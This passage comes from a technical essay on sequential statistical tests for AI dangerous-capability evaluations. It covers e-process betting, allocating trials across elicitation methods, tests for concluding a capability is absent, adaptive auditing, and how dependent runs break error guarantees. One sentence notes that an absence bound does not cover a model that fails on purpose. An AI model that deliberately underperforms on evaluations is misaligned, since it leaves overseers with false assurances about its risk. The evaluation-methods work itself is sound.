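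Growth per dollar ignores fixed costs. If fine-tuning costs $1,000 to prepare and $1 a run afterwards, its growth per dollar may look excellent once the training is done, but the evaluator should compare total costs before starting. An evaluator with plenty of money but only five days of access should compare growth per hour instead. And if the developer would respond differently to a danger found by plain prompting than to one found by fine-tuning, finding the cheapest way to reject the global null is not enough, and the evaluator needs a budget for each method's null.

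### Giving up on a good method

The simplest rule is to try each method a few times and then keep using whichever has done best. Suppose fine-tuning succeeds on 10% of runs and the others on 2%, and an evaluator runs each method ten times. There is a 35% chance that fine-tuning has not succeeded yet, and a 33% chance that at least one other method has. Both happen in about 12% of evaluations. In those cases, an evaluator who then always runs the method with the highest observed success rate will never return to fine-tuning, because another method's observed rate will stay above zero while fine-tuning's stays at zero.

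Choosing the next method by its wealth instead of its success rate helps, but not always. Xu and colleagues sketch a greedy rule that runs whichever method has the largest e-process among those the evaluator hasn't yet named. With a fixed bet on 10%, this rule tends to correct itself, because a weak method's wealth keeps shrinking until another method has more. With learned bets, it can get stuck. Suppose prompting and the scaffold never succeed, so that their wealth levels off at 0.41. If fine-tuning has a true rate of 5%, there is about a one-in-four chance that it succeeds exactly once in its first 42 trials, which leaves its wealth at 0.40. In that case, the evaluator would spend the rest of the budget on prompting and the scaffold.

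Lin and colleagues avoid this with random draws. For each method, they draw a number centred on its average log growth per trial, with a spread that narrows as trials accumulate. They then run the method with the highest draw, so they still occasionally run methods with poor records. They aim to find every method that exceeds its threshold, and in their simulations this rule was more efficient than the greedy one.

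### Methods that improve during the evaluation

The optimality results assume that each arm's success rate stays the same. In practice, engineers read the transcripts, find out why a scaffold fails and fix it. The old results then misrepresent the new version. Suppose a scaffold fails 30 times because of a bug, and the repaired version succeeds 10% of the time. An evaluator who estimates the rate from the whole record, starting from one imaginary success in ten trials, will bet on 2.5%. The first success then multiplies the wealth by only 1.25, whereas a fresh start would have multiplied it by 5. A bandit rule that uses the old record may also delay the repaired scaffold's next run.

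A substantially changed method therefore needs its own record for choosing bets and allocating runs, though the money already won or lost still counts. Starting a new record after every small change would waste runs on relearning the same success rate. It is better to tune on development tasks, as METR's guidelines recommend, and move a new version into the test only occasionally.

Bandit models also leave out a feedback loop between running a method and improving it, because engineers improve the methods whose failures they can study. If a rule stops running the scaffold after a bad start, nobody sees the transcripts that would have revealed the bug. A few development runs on every method can prevent this, even if the evaluator leaves their results out of the test.

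### Running trials in parallel

When agent runs take hours, evaluators start many of them at once and have to choose all the methods before any result arrives. If 100 trials run in three large batches, there are only two chances to move runs between methods. SPRUCE would also send a whole batch to one method, unless the evaluator counted runs in progress as trials when computing the bonus. The random draws of Lin and colleagues spread a batch across methods because each run gets a new draw. Smaller batches allow more learning but leave some machines idle.

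Early stopping also saves less when runs are done in parallel. An evaluator who starts 40 runs together uses the budget for all 40 even if the first 15 would have been enough. Results should enter the e-process in the order the runs *started*. If successful runs tend to finish sooner than failed ones, entering results as they arrive would inflate the wealth early and could cause a false alarm. Runs that may succeed or fail together need the averaging described earlier.

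### A minimum share for every method

A simple way to protect against a bad start is to reserve part of the budget for each method, regardless of the results so far. The table shows the approximate chance of rejecting the global null within 100 trials if fine-tuning succeeds 10% of the time and the other two methods each succeed 2% of the time. The evaluator bets on 10% throughout and uses the equal average.

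| Minimum share per method | Fine-tuning gets its minimum plus all remaining trials | Fine-tuning gets only its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One third (rotation) | 39% | 39% |
| 20% | 65% | 16% |
| 10% | 78% | 7% |
| None | 86% | 0% |

The two columns show extremes. In a real evaluation, fine-tuning would probably start with its minimum share and gain more after its first successes. A minimum of 10% or 20% reduces power by a fairly modest amount when the evaluator favours the right method, and it gives a neglected method a chance to recover. With 150 arms, reserving even 1% of runs for each would be impossible, so the evaluator would have to group similar arms or rotate the reserved runs among them.

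If some methods cost more per trial than others, the evaluator should set each method's minimum share in dollars rather than trials. Giving one trial in five to a scaffold that costs $10 per trial, and the rest to prompts that cost $0.50, would spend 83% of the money on the scaffold.

The evaluator should also decide how long a method must fail before losing its extra runs. A method with a 10% success rate has a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row, and one with a 5% rate has a 36% chance. Before the evaluation, the evaluator can simulate the whole plan with several sets of success rates, including one where the best method starts badly and one where it improves halfway through. If the plan often misses the capability in those simulations, they can change the shares. They can also change the shares during the test.

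## Stopping with the conclusion that the capability is absent

Failing to reach a wealth of 20 does not show that the model lacks the capability, even if the evaluator divided the budget well. With the usual bet on 10%, 100 trials of a single method miss a true success rate of 5% about 64% of the time.

A very low wealth does not show that the capability is absent either, because it is mainly evidence against the success rate the evaluator bet on. After 60 straight failures, the bet on a 10% rate has left 0.006 of the starting wealth, yet a method that succeeds 2% of the time has a 30% chance of failing 60 times in a row.

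The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their evaluation results, which often seem strong, indicate safety. METR (2026) found a smaller error in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, where the summary of a survey counted one missing response as negative. METR also thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size.

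### Betting against every method

To claim absence, the evaluator has to reject the presence null:

H₀: pₐ ≥ p₀ for at least one arm *a*

H₁: pₐ < p₀ for every arm *a*

The presence null is a union, so it is true if even one arm is at or above 2%, whereas Sandoval and colleagues define the global null as an intersection.

For each arm, the evaluator plays the betting game in reverse, with money on the rate being *below* 2%. The wealth Vₙ starts at 1 and changes after each trial of that arm:

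Vₙ = Vₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ(p₀ − Yₙ))

The stake λₙ can be at most 1/(1 − p₀), or about 1.02, so one failure raises the wealth by at most about 2%. If the arm's rate is 2% or more, the expected multiplier is at most 1, and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes this kind of sequential test for whether an average is at or above a chosen maximum.

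The evaluator rejects the presence null when the *smallest* of the reversed wealths reaches 20. This is valid because, if the presence null is true, some arm has a rate of at least 2%, and that arm's reversed wealth is a test supermartingale. The smallest wealth can never exceed that arm's wealth, whichever arm it is, so the smallest wealth is an e-process. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) takes the minimum for the same reason, for a null under which at least one of several forecast comparisons goes a certain way.

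This e-process, the smallest wealth across methods, is not a test supermartingale. Suppose plain prompting has a success rate of 2% and a reversed wealth of 10, while the scaffold never succeeds and has a reversed wealth of 1. The next scaffold trial is certain to fail and raise the smallest wealth, even though the presence null is true. The e-process is still valid, because the smallest wealth can't exceed the wealth from plain prompting.

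The e-process for every method has to reach 20, but this threshold does not rise with the number of methods. An extra method adds another chance of a false alarm when the evaluator tests the global null, whereas here it adds another condition to meet before concluding that the capability is absent. A method with a true success rate of exactly 2% has a 4.9% chance of failing in all 149 of its trials. If two independent methods both have that rate, the chance that both fail in all their trials is only 0.24%. With three methods, the worst case is that one succeeds 2% of the time and the other two never succeed, and a threshold of 20 already limits the chance of a false conclusion to 5% in that case. Factories have long used the same logic. Berger, in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposes testing each quality of a product individually and accepting the product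 only if it passes every test.

The arms can reach a wealth of 20 at different times, because the evaluator can stop running each arm when it does and hold its wealth fixed from then on.

### How many failures are enough

At the highest stake, each failure multiplies the reversed wealth by 1/0.98, and a success reduces it to zero. The wealth therefore reaches 20 after 149 straight failures, or 447 for all three methods. A fixed-size test that allows no successes needs the same number of trials.

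If the evaluator bets on a success rate of zero, a single success permanently reduces the wealth to zero. The evaluator can hedge by betting on a low rate instead. With a bet on 0.5%, each failure multiplies the wealth by 1.0153 and each success divides it by 4.

| Evaluator bets on | Failures needed with no success | With one success | With two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 149 | never enough | never enough |
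| 0.1% | 157 | 313 | 469 |
| 0.5% | 198 | 289 | 380 |
| 1% | 296 | 364 | 432 |

The hedge on 0.5% requires 49 more failures per method if no attempt succeeds. Splitting the starting money equally between the bets on 0% and 0.5% is a reasonable compromise. Stopping then requires 165 failures if there are no successes and 335 if there is one.

These figures assume a 5% limit on false clearances. Because the public bears most of the harm from a false clearance, an evaluator may want a stricter limit. At 1%, the wealth has to reach 100, which takes 228 straight failures per method and 684 in all.

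### Rates between zero and the threshold

A model that lacks the capability under the 2% definition can still succeed occasionally. The table shows what happens if all three methods have the same true success rate and their trials are independent.

| True rate of each method | Bet on 0%: chance that all three clear | Bet on 0.5%: chance that all three clear within 290 trials each | Bet on 0.5%: average total trials with no limit |
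|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 594 |
| 0.1% | 64% | 91% | 650 |
| 0.5% | 11% | 22% | 1,100 |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 7,700 |
| 1.5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | no growth |

With a bet on 0.5%, the wealth stops growing if the true rate is above about 1.08%. Even an evaluator who knew the true rate and bet on it would still need about 960 trials per method at a rate of 1%, 4,300 at 1.5% and 115,000 at 1.9%. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials. Showing that the capability is present when the rate is 2.1%, just above the threshold, takes about as many trials as showing that it is absent at 1.9%.

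It is therefore sensible to decide in advance for which rates no verdict is needed. *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem* (Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues, 2019) uses two thresholds with a "gray zone" between them. The procedure has to answer correctly, with a chosen probability, if some arm is above the upper threshold or if all arms are below the lower one. If the highest rate falls in between, either answer is acceptable. In the running case, an evaluator could set the thresholds at 2% and 0.5% and budget for about 1,100 trials.

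The alternative is to test for absence at a lower threshold, which gives a margin. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers need a large margin of safety to claim a model is incapable, because later scaffolding may make it more dangerous. Ruling out 0.5% instead of 2% takes 598 straight failures per method, four times as many.

### Why choosing the next method saves little

When one elicitation method works, a good allocation rule can cut the number of trials severalfold, because the evaluator needs only that method. But to claim that the capability is absent, the evaluator needs enough failures from every method. With three methods that never succeed, that takes 447 failures in total, regardless of the order of the trials.

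Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, prove a limit of this form for the mirror-image problem, where the question is whether the lowest of several averages falls below a threshold. Translated to the running case, the smallest possible expected number of trials is proportional to

- 1/d(pₐ, p₀) for the best arm *a*, if some arm is above the threshold
- the sum of 1/d(pₐ, p₀) over *all* arms, if none is

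where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that also gives the growth rate of the best bet. If the three rates are 0%, 0.5% and 1%, clearing them takes about 148, 366 and 960 trials with ideal bets, so 65% of the budget goes to the method closest to the threshold. An evaluator who runs each method until it clears arrives at these shares without any allocation rule.

Tabata and colleagues give a lower limit with explicit constants. For three methods that never succeed and a 5% limit on each error, any procedure of the kind they study needs more than 393 trials on average, so 447 can't be reduced by much. Their own algorithm is less suitable here because its confidence limits don't account for how little outcomes vary when successes are rare. With thresholds of 0.5% and 2%, it would need almost 19,000 straight failures to clear one method, compared with 149 for the reversed e-process.

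Allocation still matters because the evaluator doesn't know in advance whether the test will find the capability present or absent. Kaufmann and colleagues show that, of two standard rules, Thompson sampling is efficient only if some method's success rate exceeds the threshold, and choosing by confidence limits is efficient only if none does. Their "Murphy Sampling" is efficient in both cases in the long run. In the running example, the evaluator would draw a plausible set of success rates from their current beliefs, redraw the set until at least one rate exceeds 2%, and run the method with the highest rate. If one method works, it soon gets most of the trials. If none does, the trials spread out in roughly the proportions needed to conclude that the capability is absent.

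The evaluator can save more trials by shortening the list of elicitation methods to test. For example, if concluding that the capability is absent with the agent scaffold at a high token limit also implies that it is absent at a lower one, the evaluator can skip the 149 trials at the lower limit.

### Sequential tests and the reach of a benchmark

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a negative finding as a one-sided test of whether the success rate is below a safety threshold. They derive exact tests for a fixed number of trials and a sequential version based on Wald's test. When the capability is absent, the sequential test gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average.

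In the running case, suppose the evaluator wants a 5% limit on false clearances and a 95% chance of clearing a method whose true rate is 0.5%. The smallest fixed test runs 523 trials and clears the method if at most five succeed. Wald's test between 0.5% and 2% needs roughly 340 trials on average when the true rate is 0.5%, which is 35% fewer. A sequential test saves nothing compared with the fixed test that runs 149 trials and permits no successes, so the saving depends on the evaluator wanting a test that can still clear a method after a few successes.

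Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their tests to published data. They conclude that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

How low a threshold can an evaluator hope to test? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for benchmarks in which no prompt produces a harmful output. The calculation compares a worrying rate *p* with an acceptable rate, usually half as large. A clean result on *n* prompts changes the odds in favour of the worrying rate by a factor of

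Λ₀ = ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

This is the reciprocal of the reversed wealth for a bet on half the threshold. With a threshold of 2%, 149 trials without a success favour a success rate of 1% over 2% by a factor of only 4.5. That is rather weak evidence against 2%, though the same trials are good evidence against it if the alternative is zero.

| Worrying rate | Clean trials to double the odds of the acceptable rate | Clean trials to keep false certification below 5% | Clean trials to shift the odds tenfold |
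|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The eight public test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to meet the 5% standard at a rate of 1%, but none is large enough at a rate of 0.1%. With at most 100,000 trials, developers cannot even double the odds for rates below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that for such rare harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

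Capability tests may reach the limit much sooner. If each attempt has a 0.02% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out that success rate takes about 15,000 straight failures per method, which would cost $150,000 per method at $10 a run.

Kaur's results assume a fixed scoring rule, approximately independent trials, and test prompts that represent real use. They also depend on what counts as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each to the last reply, has run one trial, and repeating it means starting from scratch. If such a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 10% against acceptable ones, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. These success rates are illustrative, and Kaur says evaluators would have to measure the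 90% rate on a model known to have the capability.

Kaur works in industry, at APIsec Research Labs. Security companies sell skilled red-teaming campaigns, so this affiliation is a reason for caution about the preference for them. It matters little for the sample sizes, which readers can check with a calculator.

### When the auditor is still searching

The presence null refers to a fixed list of methods. Many auditors have no such list and choose what to try next based on their latest results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) study what this kind of search can establish in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. They look for failure modes rather than dangerous abilities. A *failure mode* is a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all inputs and on which the system's average score falls below a threshold *q*. In a dangerous-capability evaluation,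 the analogue would be a way of using the model that succeeds more than 2% of the time.

They set up two competing hypotheses. The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists, so it serves as the global null. The *auditor's null* is that, by trial *m* at the latest, the auditor's search will have settled permanently on failure modes. Rejecting the auditor's null means the system has passed this particular audit.

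Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test of the auditor's null has useful power before trial *m*, because results from the first *m* − 1 trials can't rule out a discovery at trial *m*. If a test with a 5% error limit had more than a 5% chance of passing a sound system before then, we could construct a second case in which the auditor examines the same groups until the test's verdict, then finds a failure mode by trial *m* and keeps examining it. The test would see the same kind of data before its verdict in both cases, so it would pass both equally often. But the auditor's null is true in the second case, so the test would exceed its error limit.

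The same argument doesn't rule out an early claim of absence in the running case, because the presence null concerns the success rates of listed methods, and each trial gives direct evidence about one of those rates. The auditor's null concerns what a search will find. An evaluator who keeps inventing scaffolds is in the auditor's position and can claim absence only for the versions already tested.

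The procedure runs both tests on the same trials:

1. The auditor picks a group, draws an input from it and scores the system's response.
2. The auditor updates the e-process against the model's null, and reports a failure mode if it reaches 20.
3. From trial *m* on, the auditor also updates an e-process against the auditor's null, and reports that the system has passed if that one reaches 20.

Each test can use the full 5%, since the two nulls can't both be true. The same holds for the global null and the presence null, except when the highest rate is exactly 2%.

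Zhou and colleagues' two nulls can both be false, though, because a failure mode may exist that the auditor never finds. They prove that passing the audit is equivalent to having no failure mode only if the search is certain to find one eventually, and only in the limit as *m* grows. At any finite *m*, a pass depends on the auditor as well as on the system.

Their first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions. They assigned an accuracy to each combination of subject and difficulty and used it to draw right and wrong answers at random. Accuracy in biology and physics was always at or above the 85% threshold. Chemistry accuracy was 25–40% in the worst condition, 50–75% and 60–77% in two milder ones, and 92–96% when there was no failure mode. The budget *m* was 40, the maximum was 250 questions, and they repeated each condition 100 times.

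An adaptive auditor, which trained small neural networks to predict where the system would fail, detected failure modes far more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. It did best with an e-process that learned how to bet and spread its starting money over many possible starting times, so that some was left when the auditor found the weak spot. An auditor that knew the weak spot from the start needed only 15 to 25 questions.

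The fixed plans often passed systems that had a failure mode. Those verdicts were correct in the sense that these auditors were not going to find it, but a reader could easily mistake them for proof that the system was sound. When no failure mode existed, every approach usually passed the system and none reported a failure mode. The adaptive auditor took substantially longer to pass it because it kept moving towards the hardest questions. Results were similar with *m* at 10 and 70.

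The second experiment used a real system that extracts social and medical facts from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall but only 58% in the worst category, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. In 40 repetitions with at most 400 comparisons each, the same e-process again detected the problem most often and soonest, apart from an auditor given the weak categories beforehand. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories without access to the category labels (the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84).

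These experiments are good evidence for adaptive searching, although the first used artificial right and wrong answers. A 2% threshold will require larger samples than they needed. At an 85% threshold, 19 correct answers in a row are enough to reject the auditor's null once testing begins, but at 2% it takes 149 failures in a row.

### Claims about every task

A success rate is an average over tasks, but some claims of absence are about every task, such as "The model can't break into any of these systems." In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) examine when a finite number of tests can support each kind of claim.

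When an evaluator measures a model's average performance in several settings, settings that overlap can share trials. For example, if three kinds of attacker would face different mixes of the same 50 tasks, the evaluator can draw tasks from one compromise mix and reweight the results for each attacker. The number of trials needed then depends mainly on how far the mixes differ. If the settings are unrelated, the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of settings, even if the evaluator wants to know only the worst one. The same is true of clearing separate elicitation methods.

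Wu and colleagues prove that an evaluator who tests only a small fraction of the inputs cannot reliably verify a claim about every task. They compare a model that never errs with one that errs only on a small block of inputs, whose location is unknown. The evaluator will probably miss the block, see identical results from both models, and therefore be wrong about one of them. This holds even if the models are simple circuits and the evaluator can choose each test after seeing the result of the last.

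Suppose a model can break into 100 out of a million systems. An evaluator who tries 1,000 of them at random has at most a 10% chance of including one of the 100. The average success rate is 0.01%, so the evaluator would be right to reject the presence null at 2%, but wrong to tell the owners of those 100 systems that they are safe. Knowing something about how the model's successes on different tasks are related could change this, because each result would then provide evidence about untested tasks.

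### Three reasons to stop, and what to report

An evaluator can run the tests of the global null and the presence null side by side and stop when either test reaches its limit or when the budget runs out.

| Why testing stopped | What the evaluator may report |
|---|---|
| The e-process against the global null reached 20 | At least one listed method succeeds more than 2% of the time |
| Every method's reversed wealth reached 20 | Every listed method succeeds less than 2% of the time |
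| The money or time ran out | No verdict, with an upper limit on the success rates |

Each report applies to the chosen tasks, compute limits and scoring rule, and should give the error limit for the verdict it contains.

The second report gives an upper bound for the listed methods only. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capability. They cite a new scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo's success on one class of software vulnerabilities from 5% to 71%. The bound also doesn't cover a model that fails on purpose.

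If plain prompting and fine-tuning have reached a reversed wealth of 20 but the scaffold has had too many successes, the evaluator can't reject the presence null. They may still want to report which methods have cleared. Unless they chose those methods in advance, they need to correct for having three chances to clear a method wrongly. A reversed wealth of 60 for each method named is enough, which takes 203 straight failures.

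When the budget runs out, an upper limit on the success rate is much more useful than "no evidence of the capability". The evaluator can get one by playing the reversed game against every candidate rate, each time betting that the true rate is a quarter of the candidate. With no successes in 100 trials, this rules out rates above 3.9%. With one success in 100 trials, the limit is 5.7%. Suppose plain prompting gave the first result, the scaffold gave the second, and fine-tuning also had no success. The evaluator can then report with 95% confidence that the highest of the three rates is at most 5.7%. Taking the largest limit needs no correction, for the same reason that taking the smallest wealth needs none. The report should also give the numbers of trials and successes for each method. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave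 both exact counts for a yes/no harm rate.

The evaluator can also stop before the budget runs out because a verdict has become unlikely, which statisticians call stopping for *futility*. Suppose the budget allows 290 trials per method, and the scaffold has had one success in its first 100. With the bet on 0.5%, the scaffold clears only if all 190 remaining trials fail. The chance of that is 83% if its true rate is 0.1%, 39% if it is 0.5%, and 15% if it is 1%. After a second success, the scaffold could not clear within the budget. The evaluator could then save the trials still planned for clearing the other methods, or spend them on testing whether the scaffold's rate is above 2%.

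Stopping for futility can't raise the chance of a false alarm or a false clearance, so the evaluator doesn't have to fix the futility rule in advance. An evaluator who stops this way has an upper limit but no verdict, just as if the money had run out. If the developer later grants more access, the evaluator can resume both sets of bets from where they stopped.

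## When model runs are not independent

The 5% error limits hold only if the bets are fair, which depends on how the evaluator runs the trials. An evaluator who repeats each task five times in a row, lets one run read files that another left behind, or records results as they arrive can raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. The e-process arithmetic would look the same as in a sound test, so the evaluator has to check how the runs were done.

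### What the guarantee needs

For a test of the global null, the conditional-mean condition is

E[Yₙ | Fₙ₋₁] ≤ p₀ for every trial *n*, whenever the null is true

Here Yₙ is the score of trial *n*, and Fₙ₋₁ is the record of everything before that trial that could affect the choice of method, the stake or the decision to stop. For a test of the presence null, the inequality is reversed. Under this null, some method has a rate of 2% or more, and the expected score of that method's next trial must never fall below 2%.

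Independent trials with a constant success rate of at most 2% meet the first condition, but the condition is much weaker than independence. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* describes an adversary who sees the past results and the evaluator's next stake, then picks the distribution of the next score. The bets remain fair as long as that distribution has the right mean. The paper also proves a converse, that even a single fixed nonzero stake gives a fair game only if the conditional mean equals the hypothesized rate on every trial, so an evaluator cannot relax the condition by betting more cautiously.

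The limit on false alarms can therefore hold even when runs are dependent. Suppose heavy traffic slows the developer's servers every night, so that plain prompting succeeds 2% of the time by day and never at night. The successes cluster, but the limit holds because the chance of success never exceeds 2%. The same slowdown can invalidate a test for absence. An evaluator who ran 149 trials at night would see no successes and clear the method, even though it reaches the 2% threshold during the day.

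Other kinds of dependence don't affect either error limit, but they can make the test slower or less predictable. The optimality results require independent trials with a constant success rate. Ramdas and Wang describe an e-process that always uses the stake that would have earned the most on past results. It can be expected to grow well only if the results are at least roughly independent and identically distributed. If fine-tuning succeeds 10% of the time at first and 3% later, stakes learned from the early results will be too high for the later ones, and the wealth will shrink.

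Dependence between runs is dangerous when it lets someone who knows the earlier runs predict a success rate above 2% when the null is true, or below 2% when the presence null is true.

### One easy task, run five times

Model A from the earlier comparison always solves one of 50 hacking tasks and never solves any of the other 49, so the global null is true. Suppose the evaluator draws a task at random, runs it five times in a row, returns it to the pool and draws again. Before every run, the evaluator bets on 10% as usual.

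The first run of each task is a fair bet, because the chance of having drawn the easy task is 2%. The second is not a fair bet, because if the first run succeeded, the next four are certain to succeed, but the evaluator still scores each success as if it had a 2% chance.

Five successes multiply the wealth by 5⁵, or 3,125, and five failures multiply it by 0.918⁵, or 0.653. After 11 impossible tasks the wealth is 0.0092, and the easy task would raise it to 28.9, but after 12 the easy task would raise it only to 18.9. The evaluator therefore raises a false alarm if the easy task appears in the first 12 draws, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹², or 21.5%. The easy task can also cause a false alarm later if it comes up twice in fairly quick succession. With no limit on the number of trials, this brings the total probability of a false alarm to about 29%.

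The expected multiplier for each task is 0.02 × 3,125 + 0.98 × 0.653, or about 63. In a fair game, it would be at most 1.

False clearances are even more likely. At the highest stake, the reversed wealth reaches 20 after 149 straight failures, which now takes only 30 draws. The chance that all 30 draws miss the easy task is 55%, while the chance of a false clearance is supposed to be at most 5%.

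A model that solved every task 2% of the time would cause no trouble, because a success on one run would not change the chance of success on the next. Most models fall somewhere in between. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another. If the rates average exactly 2% and have variance *V*, two runs of the same task multiply the wealth by 1 + λ²*V* on average, so any variation in difficulty makes the game unfair. Suppose the model solves one task in ten 20% of the time and never solves the rest. Five runs per task then multiply the wealth by 2.2 on average, even though no task is certain to be solved.

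Repeated success on the same task is a sign that runs are not independent. If every task had a 2% success rate and runs were independent, only 0.4% of tasks would have two or more successes in five runs.

### Three ways to repair the test

The simplest fix is the sampling rule recommended earlier, under which each trial uses a task drawn at random from the full pool, including tasks already used. The chance of success is then 2% on every trial, whatever the earlier results. The only drawback is that switching tasks may take time.

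An evaluator who wants to keep the five runs can treat their average as a single score. The score is 1 for the easy task and 0 for the others, and its expected value is 2%. The false-alarm rate drops back to 2.9%, but in this example the last four runs of each task add no information.

Repeated runs of each task add more evidence if the tasks are similar in difficulty, provided the evaluator increases the bet. An average of five runs varies less than a single result, so it can support a larger bet. The table uses the same approximation as before to compare two models that both have a 10% success rate.

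| Model | Fresh task for each run, stake 4.08 | Average of five runs, stake 4.08 | Average of five runs, stake 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 10% of the time | 36 runs | 72 runs | 39 runs |
| Always solves 5 of the 50 tasks, never the rest | 36 runs | 178 runs | no growth |

The evaluator doesn't know in advance which kind of model they have, so fresh tasks are the safer choice unless setting up a task is expensive.

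Another repair is to run each task once, in random order, with bets designed for sampling without replacement. If *k* of the *N* tasks are done and the model has solved *S* of them, a null average of p₀ implies an average of

m = (*N*p₀ − *S*)/(*N* − *k*)

among the tasks that remain. After ten failures, for example, the one easy task must be among the other 40, so the chance of success on the next trial is 2.5%. An ordinary bet against 2% is then too generous. If the evaluator stopped at the first success, their wealth would average 1.21. The corrected bet uses *m* in place of p₀. As *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) shows, it also works for a null of "at most p₀", because a lower true average only lowers the chance of success.

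The gain can be large. With 50 tasks, the null allows the model to solve at most one, so a second solved task refutes it. If the model can solve five of the tasks, refuting the null takes 17 runs on average, compared with 43 when each trial draws from the full set. Clearing the model is also faster. After *n* straight failures, the reversed wealth is 50/(50 − *n*), which passes 20 at the 48th failure instead of the 149th.

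| Procedure, with one task always solved and 49 never | False alarms, with no limit on trials | False clearances | Failures needed to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random task for every run | 2.9% | 4.9% | 149 |
| Five runs in a row, each a separate bet | 29% | 55% | 149 |
| Five runs in a row, averaged | 2.9% | 4.9% | 745 |
| Each task once, with corrected bets | 0% | 4% | 48 |

The result in the last row depends on a strong assumption. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* treats the population as a list of fixed numbers, with only their order random. That fits a model that, on each task, either always succeeds or always fails. If the model instead has a 2% chance of solving each task, there is a 26% chance that it solves two or more of the 50. The evaluator could then correctly conclude from the test that the model solved more than 2% of the tasks on this occasion,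 but would be wrong to say that its success *rate* exceeds 2%.

### How much repeated runs add in practice

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how closely runs of the same task agree. They ran 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, five times with each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 scored runs. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems.

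The usual measure of this agreement is the *intraclass correlation* ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 in the example with one easy task and 0 when every task has the same success rate. For an evaluator who wants to generalize to new tasks, *R* runs of one task are worth

*R*/(1 + (*R* − 1)ρ)

single runs of different tasks. This is the *effective sample size*. The median ρ in the study was 0.744, at which five runs are worth 1.26. Even unlimited runs are worth only 1/ρ, or 1.34. Repetition could therefore narrow the confidence interval for the median model's score by at most 14%, and by at most 23% for the model whose results varied most between runs.

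Treating all 495 runs of a model under one prompt as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as it should have been for the same 99 problems. If an evaluator cares only about these problems and has run each one equally often, differences in their difficulty add no uncertainty to the result. With the correct intervals for new problems, Zhou, Wen and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking.

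Even if the evaluator limits the conclusion to a fixed set, the second result does not justify repeating tasks freely, because an early-stopping test may end after a dozen tasks, before the easy and hard ones balance out. To benefit from that balance, the evaluator could score each complete pass through the set as one observation. With one easy task in 50, every pass averages exactly 2% and the wealth stays the same. With five, every pass averages 10%, and two passes at the highest stake bring the wealth to 25. Those two passes take 100 runs, and with a less consistent model, one pass without a success at that stake would reduce the wealth to zero.

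Running each task repeatedly makes more sense when tasks are expensive to write. If a new task costs c_p and a run costs c_g, Zhou, Wen and colleagues calculate that running each task about 0.53√(c_p/c_g) times gives the most precise estimate for a given budget. Five runs per task are best if a task costs about 88 times as much as a run. If a specialist hacking task cost $5,000 to build and each run cost $10, the formula would give about 12 runs.

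Evaluators shouldn't apply these numbers directly to a dangerous-capability test. The programming problems needed a single answer rather than a long agent run, and most were either easy or hopeless for a given model. The study also used a fairly low *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and a higher one would make repeated runs more informative. But evaluators can measure ρ for their own setup. In the study, two or three runs on half of the problems predicted ρ on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. Evaluators can run such a pilot on development tasks, without using up any of the test.

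### Runs that copy or influence each other

Repeated runs of a model can differ even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that computers round numbers at every step, and that the rounding depends on the hardware, the software and even which other requests the server is processing at the same time. It cites 2025 work by Yuan and colleagues in which such differences changed the accuracy of models that reason at length by up to 9%.

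Small differences in wording between two transcripts are therefore not good evidence that the trials were independent, because the model may have followed the same plan both times. Reusing a *random seed*, the number that determines a program's sequence of random choices, could also make runs dependent, as could a service that stores answers and returns them again. Zhou, Wen and colleagues list stored answers as a possible flaw in their study because they could not check for them.

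Identical opening steps and suspiciously equal running times are signs of copying between runs. The evaluator can use a new seed for every run, turn off answer caching, and set the temperature that the people in the threat model would use. Drawing a new task for each run protects against most of the remaining similarity, but a shared seed can still make results on different tasks correlated.

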